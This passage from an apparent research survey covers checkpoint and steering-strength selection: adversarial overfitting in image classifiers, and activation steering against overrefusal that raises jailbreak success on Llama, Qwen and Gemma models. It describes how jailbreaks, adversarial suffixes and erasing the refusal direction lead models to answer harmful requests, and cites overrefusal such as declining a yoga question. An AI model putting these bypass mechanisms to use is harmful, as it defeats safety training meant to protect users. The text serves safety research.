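The variant with the highest clean accuracy has no robustness, and a developer who selected it would give up 46 points of robust accuracy. It leads the next variant by only 0.03 points, so with different random seeds, selecting on clean accuracy might have produced a network with 42% robust accuracy. Collapsed and healthy networks can have nearly the same clean accuracy. The runs that stopped in time score around 15 points lower on clean accuracy, although part of that gap probably reflects unfinished training.

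Wong and colleagues suggest that the collapse comes from a lack of variety in the training attack. Starting from the unaltered image, FGSM either changes each color value by exactly 8, up or down, or leaves it alone. The network can learn to withstand those changes but not the ones in between. Consistent with this, when they ran PGD on a collapsed network, the successful changes tended to fall between zero and the limit of 8.

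Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, followed the collapse more closely by retraining the simplest FGSM method and saving the weights every 100 batches. Between two consecutive saves, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine similarity between the training attack and a PGD attack (1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones) fell from 0.82 to 0.00.

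Clean accuracy doesn't reveal the loss of robustness, because once the single-step attack stops finding harmful changes, the network is in effect training on clean images and gets better at classifying them. Accuracy under the training attack rises for the same reason.

A slightly stronger test attack can fail too. Accuracy under a three-step version of PGD rose to 86% as the network collapsed. Pan attributes this to gradient masking, in which the gradients around an image become so uninformative that a short attack gets stuck before finding harmful changes nearby. Selecting by clean, FGSM or three-step PGD accuracy would therefore choose the collapsed network over the healthy one.

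The training loss is hardly more useful for deciding when to stop. Pan took pairs of weights, one from the training run and one from a running average that stayed robust throughout, and tested networks at points on the line between them. For pairs saved after the collapse, moving from the average to the current weights changed the training loss by at most 7.5% but removed 69–77% of the robustness.

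To catch the collapse, Wong and colleagues ran five-step PGD on one batch of training images at the end of every epoch and stopped training if accuracy suddenly dropped. Training images are enough for this check because the collapse happens when the training attack is too weak. Rice and colleagues point out, however, that robust overfitting occurs under the same attack that the developer trains on, and only held-out images expose it. A single-step run that avoids the sudden collapse can still suffer from robust overfitting if it goes on long enough.

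### What changed with generated data

Robust overfitting became much less of a problem when developers had far more training images. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) used a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to add up to 50 million images to the 50,000 in CIFAR-10's training set. They trained networks for 400 epochs with different amounts of generated data. Each epoch drew a fixed number of images from the real and generated sets, so the total amount of training stayed the same.

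| Generated images | Most robust epoch | Accuracy under PGD, best | Accuracy under PGD, last |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91 | 55.7% | 46.5% |
| 50,000 | 171 | 57.0% | 50.0% |
| 100,000 | 274 | 59.9% | 55.0% |
| 200,000 | 365 | 61.7% | 60.3% |
| 500,000 | 395 | 63.9% | 63.7% |
| 1 million | 394 | 64.7% | 64.5% |
| 50 million | 395 | 65.4% | 65.2% |

Without generated images, the last checkpoint's robust accuracy is 9.2 points lower than the best checkpoint's. With 500,000 or more, the gap is less than 0.2 points, and the best checkpoint comes almost at the end of training. With 20 million, networks kept improving as Wang and colleagues lengthened training from 400 to 2,400 epochs.

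The cause of robust overfitting is still disputed, but these results fit the common view that the original dataset is too small for a network to learn robustness that carries over to new images. Without generated data, robust accuracy at the last epoch was nearly 60 points higher on training images than on test images.

In Wang and colleagues' run without generated data, clean accuracy fell from 84.4% at the most robust checkpoint to 82.2% at the end. Choosing between those two checkpoints by clean accuracy would therefore have selected the more robust one, unlike in Rice and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment. The two teams used different training objectives and learning-rate schedules, and Wang and colleagues also averaged weights over time. Whether clean accuracy favors the robust checkpoint can thus depend on the training recipe, even on the same dataset.

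### Checkpoint choice in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use generated images to train robust classifiers. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports that these images consistently improve robustness on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. But many studies train without them, and in those studies the stopping time still matters.

In *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared optimizers, the algorithms that turn gradients into weight updates, without using generated data. They trained on CIFAR-10 with 60 combinations of five network architectures, three optimizers and four choices of training attack. For each combination, they reported the last checkpoint and the checkpoint with the best robustness on a small validation set, using attacks that limit the change to each color value. In 50 of the 60, the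 last checkpoint had higher clean accuracy but lower robust accuracy under these attacks than the one chosen by validation.

With a standard optimizer and a small network, for example, clean accuracy rose from 78.6% at the checkpoint picked for robustness to 82.4% at the last checkpoint, while robust accuracy fell from 45.8% to 41.7%. The count of 50 partly reflects how Yan and colleagues chose the checkpoints, since a checkpoint picked for robustness will usually be more robust than another. The rise in clean accuracy is more informative because they did not choose the last checkpoint for its clean accuracy. In their ImageNet run with the same optimizer, clean accuracy fell from 56.0% to 51.0% and robust accuracy from 22.2% to 8.4%, so clean validation would have favored the more robust checkpoint, as it did on ImageNet in 2020.

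One of their runs shows how much the choice of validation attack matters. They trained a large network against two attacks. The first limits the change to each color value. The second limits the total change across the image, so it can alter a few values heavily. Between the selected checkpoint and the last, accuracy fell from 40.0% to 37.9% under the first attack and from 47.7% to 11.1% under the second. A developer who validated with only the first attack might have accepted the last checkpoint, whose accuracy on clean images was also ten points higher.

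*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that robust overfitting is less pronounced when changes to the input are limited to 2/255 than at larger limits such as 8/255.

Early stopping on attacked validation data is now common practice. *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) uses it with PGD, then tests the trained networks with stronger attacks. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports both the early-stopped and the last checkpoint of every method. Its new training method, BETA-AT, does not suffer from robust overfitting. BETA-AT is well ahead of the other methods at the last checkpoint but about level with them under early stopping, so reporting only the last checkpoint would have made the improvement look much larger.

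Validating against an attack can still fail if the attack is too weak. Pan's experiments follow a benchmark protocol that chooses checkpoints by their accuracy under ten-step PGD on 1,000 validation images. Pan ran a stronger single-step training method four times on CIFAR-10, and two of the runs collapsed. Under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, networks from the two healthy runs had about 50.7% accuracy, while those from the collapsed runs averaged about 7.5%. In one collapsed run, accuracy under ten-step PGD stayed high on the validation images even though robustness on the test set disappeared.

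Pan proposes checking the PGD score after every epoch and, if it drops more than 8 points below its previous best, replacing the current weights with their running average. None of the four CIFAR-10 runs with this safeguard collapsed, and their average accuracy under AutoAttack was 50.45%. But with a threshold of 10 points, one run reset an epoch later, after the running average had also deteriorated, and ended at 7.9%. Four successful runs are also weak evidence that the method is reliable, because Pan calculates that the true collapse rate could still be as high as 53%.

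### Language models

Adversarial training of language models has the same two-level structure, where one level finds inputs that make the model misbehave and the other trains it to behave well on them. Searching for harmful prompts is slow because text cannot change by tiny amounts the way a pixel can. Latent adversarial training avoids this search by altering the model's internal activations instead.

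*Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) develops a version of this method that uses many alterations at once. The inner attack learns directions to add to the activations in an early layer, favoring those that cause large shifts in a later layer, are consistent across harmful prompts and differ from one another. The outer step trains the model to refuse harmful requests despite these additions, while keeping its answers to harmless requests close to the original model's.

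To find out what produced the robustness, researchers trained four variants of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model. One learned refusals from ordinary fine-tuning, with no attack on its activations. The others were trained against activation attacks along a single direction, the 64 most varied directions, or all 512. The variant trained without attacks reached the lowest training loss, and did so fastest, but it was substantially more vulnerable to altered activations and jailbreaks. Training against 64 varied directions worked about as well as using all 512.

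A developer who compared these variants by training loss would choose badly. But the losses measure tasks of different difficulty, since refusing a plain harmful request is easier than refusing one while an attacker interferes with the activations. Training loss also isn't measured on held-out data, and the experiment compares training methods rather than checkpoints of one run. The experiment is therefore closer to Wong and colleagues' comparison of training attacks than to Rice and colleagues' study of stopping times.

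The paper's main results can be used to test the clean rule with overrefusal rate, a clean score that developers do use. Chen and colleagues compared their method with four earlier defenses on three models, using seven kinds of jailbreak. On Qwen and Llama-3-8B, their method had both the lowest overrefusal rate and the lowest average harmfulness score under attack (lower is safer), so the clean rule would have selected the safest of the five defenses. On Mistral-7B, the clean rule would have selected an earlier defense that had slightly less overrefusal than their method, 3.3% against 4.2%, but a higher average harmfulness score, 10.9 against 5.3.

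As with classifiers, robustness to one attack may not extend to others. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026) tested a variant of Llama3-8B trained on prompts from a diffusion model, without attacks on its internal representations. The Inpainting attack succeeded 23% of the time, much less often than against earlier defenses, but the model remained vulnerable to other attacks. Adding the internal attacks to training made it robust to both Inpainting and the other attacks. The study also plots robustness to Inpainting against compliance with harmless requests at different training settings, so a developer can see both scores before choosing a setting.

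Little published work examines checkpoint choice within a single run of adversarial training for language models, and none matches Rice and colleagues' epoch-by-epoch comparison of clean and robust scores. *Fool's Gold* (2026) presents a related defense, meant to stop people from removing the safety training of models with public weights. It chose checkpoints using preset stopping rules, fresh attacks and a limit on refusals of harmless requests.

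## Choosing how strongly to steer a model

Activation steering can give a developer even more candidates than a training run, because changing the strength requires no training. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, every token has an activation, a list of often thousands of numbers that the next layer works from. To steer the model, the developer replaces an activation h with

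h + αv,

where v is the steering vector and α is the coefficient. At α = 0 the model is unchanged, and a negative α pushes it in the opposite direction.

The usual way to get v is to collect examples that show the desired behavior and examples that don't, run both sets through the model, and subtract one set's average activation from the other's. A few hundred examples can be enough.

### The settings

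The developer has to choose how to compute v, which layer and token positions to add it at, and what coefficient to multiply it by. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) computes a candidate vector for each layer and for several positions at the end of the prompt, then scores them all on validation prompts. A good refusal vector should make the model refuse harmless requests when added and answer harmful ones when subtracted.

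If the steering coefficient α is too small, the intended behavior doesn't appear, and if it is too large, the model's output becomes incoherent. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) analyzes the range between these extremes using a simplified language model. As α grows, the probability of most tokens rises to a peak and then falls. Tokens unrelated to the target concept peak earlier than related ones, which suggests a middle range where the model favors the concept but does not yet repeat a few tokens over and over. The peaks also vary from prompt to prompt, so a single coefficient won't be ideal for all of them.

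Developers usually look for this middle range with clean validation data. *LocUS* (2026) excludes any coefficient that more than doubles the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text) or lowers its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by more than 1%. It then picks the remaining coefficient with the best score on the target behavior. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), a study of steering against sycophancy, also tries a coefficient of zero, but its rule can only select a nonzero one. Neither selection rule includes a test of the model under attack.

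### The rule in Goyal and Daumé III's study

Goyal and Daumé III compared five methods of reducing overrefusal:

- Difference-in-means subtracts one average activation from another, as described above.
- Linear probing trains a simple classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart and uses its weights as the vector.
- The supervised steering vector method adjusts v directly until the model becomes more likely to give the desired responses.
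- Rank-1 representation finetuning combines the goals of the previous two methods and adds a penalty that keeps the intervention sparse.
- Partial orthogonalization finds one direction for refusing harmless requests and another for refusing harmful ones, reduces the overlap between them, and deletes what is left of the first from the model's activations.

They used 256 training examples and 100 validation examples. For the first four methods, they tried coefficients of 0.5, 1, 2, 3 and 4. Partial orthogonalization has no coefficient because it deletes a direction instead of adding one. To choose the position, they searched every layer and the last five tokens.

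Goyal and Daumé III chose the settings that maximized

compliance with harmless but suspicious-looking requests − compliance with harmful requests

on the validation set, where compliance means that the response contains no typical refusal phrase. Suppose that at one coefficient the model answers 90% of the harmless requests and 5% of the harmful ones, and at a higher coefficient it answers 95% and 15%. The rule picks the lower coefficient, 85 points to 80. It therefore gives safety as much weight as helpfulness, but none of the harmful requests in the validation set came with a jailbreak.

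Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, so trying every combination of layer, position and coefficient would produce 800 candidates per method. With that many candidates and only 100 examples, the Hoeffding bound from the first section allows errors of up to 23 points in a measured compliance rate. Real errors are probably much smaller, partly because neighboring settings produce similar models, but 100 examples are still too few to reliably separate candidates only a few points apart.

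The chosen coefficients suggest that the grid was also too narrow. In five of the 16 combinations of method and model, the rule picked 0.5, the smallest value in the grid, so a weaker setting might have scored better. One chosen coefficient is listed as 5.0, which is not in the stated grid.

### Safety with and without jailbreaks

Goyal and Daumé III define specificity as the requirement that steering change only the behavior it targets, and divide it into three parts. General specificity means the model stays fluent and keeps its unrelated abilities. Control specificity means the model keeps a closely related behavior, in this case refusing harmful requests. Robust specificity means the model keeps that behavior when the inputs shift, for example under attack.

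The test of robust specificity used 25 jailbreak texts from a public collection, each placed before 100 harmful requests. Llama Guard 2, a model trained to detect harmful content, scored the responses. In the table below, a safety score of 1 means it found no harm. The table gives each change as a range across the five methods, measured on test data.

| Model | Suspicious-looking harmless requests answered | Change | Safety on plain harmful requests | Change | Safety on attacked requests | Change |
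|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.84 | +0.04 to +0.10 | 0.97 | −0.10 to +0.01 | 0.55 | −0.30 to −0.19 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.84 | +0.04 to +0.10 | 0.88 | −0.03 to +0.05 | 0.60 | −0.18 to −0.05 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.68 | +0.16 to +0.32 | 0.95 | −0.08 to +0.01 | 0.92 | −0.15 to −0.08 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.63 | +0.09 to +0.18 | 0.92 | +0.04 | 0.60 | −0.16 to −0.10 |

Averaged over all 20 combinations of method and model, safety fell by about one point (0.01) on plain harmful requests and by about 16 points on attacked ones. Safety on attacked requests fell in every combination.

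The paper reports a "35%-55% drop" in robustness on Llama-3.1-8B. These percentages are relative to the unsteered model's score of 0.55. The steered versions scored between 0.25 and 0.36, so the absolute drop was 0.19 to 0.30.

How much of the safety loss appeared on plain requests varied by model. On Llama-3.2-3B, safety fell by an average of 5 points on plain requests and 10 on attacked ones, so an ordinary safety test would have revealed about half of the loss. With linear probing, that model lost 8 points on both. On Gemma-2-2B, every method slightly improved safety on plain requests but lowered it under attack.

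General abilities mostly remained intact. The main exception was the supervised steering vector on Qwen2.5-7B, which cut the MMLU score from 0.62 to 0.33 and the score on GSM8K, a set of math problems, from 0.19 to 0.02. The selection rule had no term for general ability. A limit like the one in *LocUS* would have excluded this setting. Safety under attack fell by only 5 points with this vector, the smallest loss in the study, perhaps because the damaged model gives fewer usable answers of any kind.

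Even a developer who checks refusals and general knowledge can miss other changes. *SteeringSafety* (2025), a benchmark of steering's side effects, reports that suppressing refusal also makes models more sycophantic.

Goyal and Daumé III found the same pattern in a second task, where they steered models to trust a supplied passage over their own memory. The models got better at this and kept their accuracy when given no passage. The researchers then supplied distracting passages, such as one about the 1996 basketball champions for a question about 1994. With these passages, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 25% without steering to between 1% and 8% with steering.

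### Training the vector to keep refusals

The table shows results for versions of the methods designed to preserve refusals of harmful requests. Partial orthogonalization does this by construction. For the other four methods, Goyal and Daumé III included harmful requests paired with refusals in the examples of desired behavior. They also tested these four methods without the extra examples.

The extra examples reduced the average loss under attack only slightly, from 19 points to 16, and almost all of this improvement came from the supervised steering vector. For the other three methods, the average loss was about 17 points with or without the extra examples. The examples also made the supervised steering vector less effective at its main purpose, raising compliance with harmless requests that look suspicious. The average increase was about 10 points instead of 16.

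In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) got a more encouraging result from a similar idea. They steered Llama-3-8B to be more compliant, using a vector built from 100 harmless instructions, and attacked it with a method that rewrites each harmful request in response to the model's answers. The attack succeeded 73% of the time on the original model and 93% on the steered one. When they rebuilt the vector from 50 harmless requests with compliant answers and 50 harmful requests with refusals, the success rate fell to 76%. This was a preliminary test on one model, which had little overrefusal to fix. It refused 2% of harmless test prompts without steering and 1% with the rebuilt vector, a difference of one prompt.

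In that experiment, the harmful response rate on plain harmful requests, without any jailbreak, was 4% for the original model, 36% with the first vector and 5% with the rebuilt one. A developer who checked refusals of these requests would have noticed the problem with the first vector.

Xiong and colleagues' selection rule did not include such a check. They tried coefficients from 0 to 2 on Llama-3-8B and chose about 1.3, where the quality of answers to ordinary requests matched the unsteered model's. They reused that value on two other models. They also wanted a low refusal rate, but they measured it on 100 questions from a set of harmful requests, so their rule, as described, rewarded answering harmful questions. Goyal and Daumé III's rule penalized such answers, which may be one reason their models mostly passed the plain safety test.

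### Larger gains, larger losses

Goyal and Daumé III report that the methods that reduced overrefusal the most often also lost the most robustness. Across the five methods, the correlation between the gain in compliance with suspicious-looking requests and the loss of safety under attack is 0.90 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.95 for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.91 for Gemma-2-2B and 0.48 for Llama-3.2-3B. Five methods are too few for a precise estimate, and the pattern doesn't hold when comparing models, since Llama-3.2-3B had by far the largest average gain and the smallest average loss.

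To look for a cause, they plotted activations at the last token of the prompt along the two directions of greatest variation. Harmful requests with a jailbreak in front landed much closer to harmless requests than plain harmful ones did. A vector that makes the model more willing to answer harmless-looking requests may therefore do the same for disguised harmful ones. The plot reduces thousands of dimensions to two, so it illustrates this explanation but doesn't prove it. The next section covers more direct tests, including studies of refusal directions and the first few tokens of a response.

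### How much of the loss comes from the choice

The study gives good evidence that steering makes a model more vulnerable to adversarial attacks, and that testing with plain harmful requests reveals only part of this vulnerability. It doesn't measure how much the choice of coefficient contributes, because the researchers ran attacks only at the chosen value.

The rule could not choose to leave the model unsteered, because zero was not among the candidate strengths. This might have mattered on Llama-3.1-8B. Adding each method's gain in compliance to its change in plain safety approximates how much steering improved the rule's score. On the test data, that improvement was only 0 to 6 points over the unsteered model, and the standard error of such a score is about 4 points with 100 validation examples of each kind. The score therefore gave little reason to prefer steering on this model, where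 steering did the most damage under attack. The approximation is rough because the rule counted refusal phrases, while the safety scores came from Llama Guard 2.

The published figures do allow a rough estimate of the selection cost for a different choice, the choice between methods. Suppose a developer picks the method with the best approximate clean score on each model:

| Model | Method chosen | Its loss under attack | Smallest loss of any method | Selection cost |
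|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Partial orthogonalization | 25 points | 19 points | 6 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Partial orthogonalization | 12 points | 5 points | 7 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Partial orthogonalization | 9 points | 8 points | 1 point |
| Gemma-2-2B | Difference-in-means | 16 points | 10 points | 6 points |

The chosen methods lose 15.5 points on average, about the same as methods picked at random. Choosing the most robust method each time would reduce the average loss to 10.5 points, so roughly two-thirds of the loss would remain. The 5-point difference somewhat overstates the benefit of better selection, because the most robust method on the first two models was the supervised steering vector, which barely reduced overrefusal on one and severely damaged general abilities on the other.

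These estimates are less precise than 2,500 independent prompts would give, because the attacked prompts combine only 25 jailbreak texts with 100 requests. If the prompts were independent, the standard error of a safety score of 0.55 would be one point. If each jailbreak text worked on either every request or none, there would effectively be only 25 observations, and the standard error would be ten points. The actual standard error is probably between the two. The steered and unsteered models were tested on the same prompts, which makes the drop more certain than either score alone, but a different set of 25 texts could still produce a noticeably different drop.

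The jailbreak texts were also fixed in advance. An adaptive attack might do better against both the steered and unsteered models, so these results cannot show how large the gap between them would be under such an attack.

### Attack success at several coefficients

Two studies of other steering vectors come closer to the missing measurement because they attacked the same model at several coefficients. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) steered six models of 3 to 32 billion parameters toward or away from traits such as openness and self-awareness. They picked the layers using harmless prompts, then varied the coefficient from −1.5 to 1.5, including zero. Steering typically changed the attack success rate on plain harmful requests by less than 15 percentage points. With simple jailbreak templates, some vectors raised it by more than 30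 points, and others lowered it.

When Li and colleagues steered Qwen models more strongly toward self-awareness, the models refused fewer harmless prompts but became easier to jailbreak. A developer who selected only for low overrefusal would therefore choose the strongest setting, which is the least robust. Penalizing answers to plain harmful requests, as Goyal and Daumé III's rule does, would counteract this only to the extent that steering also makes the model answer more of them.

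In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, Li and Kasneci (2026) steered three models toward corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness. The table shows how many points each steering coefficient added to the unsteered model's attack success rate, first on plain harmful requests and then averaged over six kinds of jailbreak.

| Model | Requests | α = 0.5 | α = 1.0 | α = 1.5 |
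|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Plain | +0.2 | +0.6 | +2.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Attacked | +6.0 | +12.1 | +16.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Plain | +0.6 | +1.4 | +5.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Attacked | +9.5 | +20.6 | +29.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Plain | +0.4 | +8.0 | +24.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Attacked | +2.3 | +11.5 | +23.8 |

On Qwen2.5-14B, raising the steering strength from 0.5 to 1.5 increases the average success rate of the jailbreaks by 19.5 points, but increases the success rate of plain harmful requests by only 4.6 points. That is about five more harmful answers on a validation set of 100 harmful requests, which a selection rule might allow in exchange for less overrefusal. On Llama-3.1-8B, the same change has about as large an effect on plain requests as on jailbroken ones, so a selection rule with a safety term would probably not select the strongest setting.

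The choice of coefficient can matter a lot, at least for these vectors. But the vectors were not designed to reduce overrefusal, and neither study picked a coefficient by a clean rule and compared it with the most robust alternative. Goyal and Daumé III suggest tuning the coefficient on jailbreak prompts, but warn that the result may not be robust to new attacks. A later section covers such protocols.

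Developers can also make a steered model safer by changing the steering vector itself. Li and Kasneci used plain and jailbroken requests to learn a single direction to remove from each steering vector. At a coefficient of 1, removing it cut the average attack success rate on Qwen2.5-14B from 26.8% to 7.5%, below the unsteered model's 9.0%, while keeping most of the intended change in behavior. A developer who searched only over coefficients for the original vector would not have tested the modified one, and the selection cost would not account for its absence.

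## Why steering can pass ordinary checks and fail under attack

In Goyal and Daumé III's experiments, steering reduced safety by about one point on plain harmful requests and by 16 points on attacked ones. A simple model of refusal produces the same kind of gap and shows how selection on clean data can widen it.

### A threshold for refusal

As a made-up example, suppose a language model gives every request a harmfulness score and refuses if the score is above 0. Within each type of request, scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The average score is 3 for plain harmful requests, 0.5 for harmful requests altered by an attack, and 0 for harmless requests that look suspicious.

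Steering against overrefusal subtracts an amount *a* from every score. If a type of request has an average score of *m*, the language model then answers a share Φ(a − m) of such requests, where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. Goyal and Daumé III's selection rule picks the *a* that maximizes

Φ(a) − Φ(a − 3),

which is compliance with suspicious-looking harmless requests minus compliance with plain harmful ones. The difference peaks halfway between the two averages, at *a* = 1.5. Beyond that point, more steering adds harmful answers faster than harmless ones.

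| *a* | Harmless requests answered | Plain harmful requests answered | Clean score | Attacked harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 0.1% | 49.9 | 30.9% |
| 0.5 | 69.1% | 0.6% | 68.5 | 50.0% |
| 1 | 84.1% | 2.3% | 81.9 | 69.1% |
| 1.5 | 93.3% | 6.7% | 86.6 | 84.1% |
| 2 | 97.7% | 15.9% | 81.9 | 93.3% |

The developer sees compliance rise from 50% to 93% on harmless requests and from 0.1% to 7% on plain harmful requests. They don't measure compliance with attacked requests, which rises from 31% to 84%.

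Most plain harmful requests are far above the threshold, so a small shift moves few of them below it, but many attacked requests are only just above it. Starting from no steering, a slight increase in *a* raises compliance with attacked requests about 80 times as much as compliance with plain ones.

If 0.5 is the weakest strength the developer tries, steering at that strength accounts for 19 points of the 53-point rise in compliance under attack, and choosing a higher strength accounts for the other 34. That choice depends largely on small differences in the clean score. Moving from *a* = 1 to *a* = 1.5 improves the clean score by 4.8 points, only about 1.3 standard errors with 100 requests of each kind, but raises compliance under attack by 15 points.

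Better refusal of plain harmful requests can leave the steered model more vulnerable to attack. If plain harmful requests averaged 4 instead of 3, the rule would select *a* = 2, and the model would answer only 2% of plain harmful requests but 93% of attacked ones. The wider safety margin on plain requests allows stronger steering before the rule detects a problem. A later section adds attacked requests to the rule.

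### The refusal direction

Real language models have something like this score. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed difference-in-means vectors pointing from 128 harmless instructions to 128 harmful ones, and kept the vector that worked best on validation prompts. Researchers call this vector the refusal direction.

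Adding this vector to the activations made the models refuse harmless requests. One declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". Erasing the vector's direction from the activations made the models answer harmful requests.

Let r be the refusal direction, scaled to length 1. The position of an activation h along it is the dot product r·h, which plays the part of the harmfulness score. Adding a steering vector v with coefficient α changes the position to

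r·(h + αv) = r·h + α(r·v).

The amount *a* in the threshold model is therefore −α(r·v). Any vector that points partly against the refusal direction lowers the score, whatever its purpose. Xiong and colleagues use the same formula to explain how steering can move harmful prompts across a boundary.

Attacks can also lower the score. Arditi and colleagues found that adversarial suffixes, strings an attacker optimizes and adds to the end of a prompt, suppress the model's refusal direction. This fits the assumption that attacked requests are closer to the threshold than plain ones.

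However, treating refusal as a single direction is a simplification. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly et al., 2026) computed separate directions for 11 sets of prompts that models decline for different reasons, such as danger, missing information or a lack of ability. The cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were almost unrelated.

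Despite these differences, the directions had similar effects on how often models refused. Joad and colleagues steered three models toward refusal and tested them on 200 prompts, half harmful and half harmless. Stronger steering along any of the directions raised refusals of both kinds of prompt. The directions differed more in how the models refused, such as by citing a policy or asking for more information. One score can therefore describe how often a model refuses, even if several internal features contribute to refusal.

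### Overlap with the refusal direction

Li and colleagues also tested whether a steering vector's overlap with the refusal direction predicts the damage from steering. They used nine vectors on each of six models, for traits such as sycophancy, openness and self-awareness. For each vector, they computed the change in attack success rate per unit of steering coefficient over the range −1.5 to 1.5. They fitted a straight line to predict this change from the vector's cosine similarity to the refusal direction.

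The table estimates, from the fitted lines, how many points each 0.1 of cosine similarity *against* refusal adds to the attack success rate at a coefficient of 1. One attack tries to control how the answer begins, and the other restricts its wording.

| Model | Plain harmful requests | Attack on the opening | Attack on the wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 2.2 | −0.1 | 3.2 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1.8 | 3.7 | 5.4 |
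| Gemma-7B | 5.2 | 8.2 | 3.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.7 | 12.5 | 6.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.0 | 18.1 | 15.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 2.9 | 19.3 | 24.2 |

In ten of the twelve comparisons, the same overlap does more harm under attack than on plain requests, as the threshold model predicts. On Qwen2.5-14B, the harm under attack is about eight or nine times as large.

Under the attack on the opening, overlap explained at least 85% of the variance between vectors in five of the models, but only 2% in the smallest, Qwen2.5-3B. Steering changed that attack's success rate on the smallest model by 1.4 points on average, compared with 20.6 on Qwen2.5-14B, so there was little variation to explain. On Qwen2.5-3B, overlap still explained 66% of the variance for plain requests and 88% for the attack on wording. With only nine vectors per model, a measured correlation of −0.93, typical of these results, is compatible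 with true values from about −0.70 to −0.99.

Some vectors made models safer, in one case lowering the attack success rate by 50 points. A trait's meaning was a poor predictor of its effect. Steering toward coordinating with other AI systems reduced attack success, as did steering toward opposition to LGBTQ rights. Both vectors point partly along the refusal direction, and reversing them had roughly the opposite effect. The second vector also sharply increased refusals of harmless requests.

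To test whether the overlap causes the damage, Li and colleagues subtracted the part of each vector that lies along the refusal direction and steered with the rest. For models larger than 3 billion parameters, this typically reduced the average change in attack success by only 15% to 25%. For Qwen2.5-14B under the attack on the opening, it fell from 20.6 points to 17.4.

The overlap therefore predicts the damage well but explains much less of it. Li and colleagues suggest that safety depends on more than one direction, and that later layers may partly restore the removed part. If safety does depend on several directions, a vector that opposes the measured one may often oppose other safety-related directions too. The overlap would then be a good predictor even though removing it does little to prevent the damage. *The Rogue Scalpel* (2026) suggests that damage doesn't require a large overlap.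 Steering in a random direction could raise compliance with harmful requests from 0% to between 1% and 13%, even though a random direction in a space of thousands of dimensions has almost no overlap with any given direction.

### The first words of an answer

Xiong and colleagues studied how the change develops as a model writes its answer. They built two vectors without using any harmful requests. One came from 100 harmless instructions, each paired with the start of a refusal and the start of a compliant answer. The other came from 400 instructions with and without a request for output in JSON, a structured text format. The ICML conference version extends the study to vectors for truthfulness and reasoning.

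The JSON vector raised the share of valid JSON on three models by 6 to 13 points, as intended. But on Llama-2-7B it also raised the success rate of plain harmful requests from 0% to 11.5%. The compliance vector raised that rate on Llama-3-8B from 2% to 38.5%, an increase so large that testing just 20 plain harmful requests would have revealed it.

The evidence that steering makes attacks more effective is stronger for one attack than for another. In a test with 400 requests, the compliance vector raised one attack's success rate on Llama-2-7B from 77% to 95%, far more than chance would explain. Xiong and colleagues also report that a second attack's success rate doubled from 10% to 20%, but this test used only 50 requests, so successes rose only from five to ten. Even if the attack succeeded again on all five original requests, a paired test would give a p-value of 0.06.

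To find where in an answer the change occurs, they took 125 harmful answers written by another model and compared the steered and unsteered models' next-token probabilities at each token. The difference between the two distributions, measured by KL divergence, was largest at the first few tokens and then quickly leveled off.

Xiong and colleagues connect this to an earlier hypothesis that safety training mostly affects the first few words of an answer. A model usually refuses after starting with an apology and helps after starting with "Sure", so a vector that makes a refusal slightly less likely at the first word can change the whole answer. The measurement could also have a less worrying explanation, at least for the JSON vector, because JSON output starts with different characters from ordinary text.

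Xiong and colleagues also plotted activations from a late layer of Llama-3-8B in two dimensions and drew a line between harmful and harmless prompts. The compliance vector moved 61% of harmful prompts to the harmless side, and the JSON vector moved 58%. But on 100 harmful questions from another benchmark, the compliance vector cut the model's refusal rate from 86% to 30%, while the JSON vector cut it only to 83%. Crossing the line is therefore a poor measure of lost safety, and they describe the plot as illustrative only.

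The result of even an ordinary refusal test depends on which model grades the responses. The figures of 86% and 30% come from a language model trained to grade refusals. When a smaller classifier was used, the same comparison showed a drop from 25% to 11%.

### Repairs that change the vector

If part of a steering vector causes the damage, a developer could try to remove that part and keep the rest. *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) did this for overrefusal. On Llama-2-7B, erasing the overrefusal direction raised compliance with suspicious-looking harmless requests from 15% to 100%, but also raised compliance with harmful ones from 2% to 46%.

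When the overrefusal direction's overlap with the refusal direction was removed first, harmful compliance stayed at 3%, and the model answered 66% of the suspicious-looking harmless requests. Compared with leaving the overlap in, this lowered harmless compliance by about 34 points and harmful compliance by 43 points.

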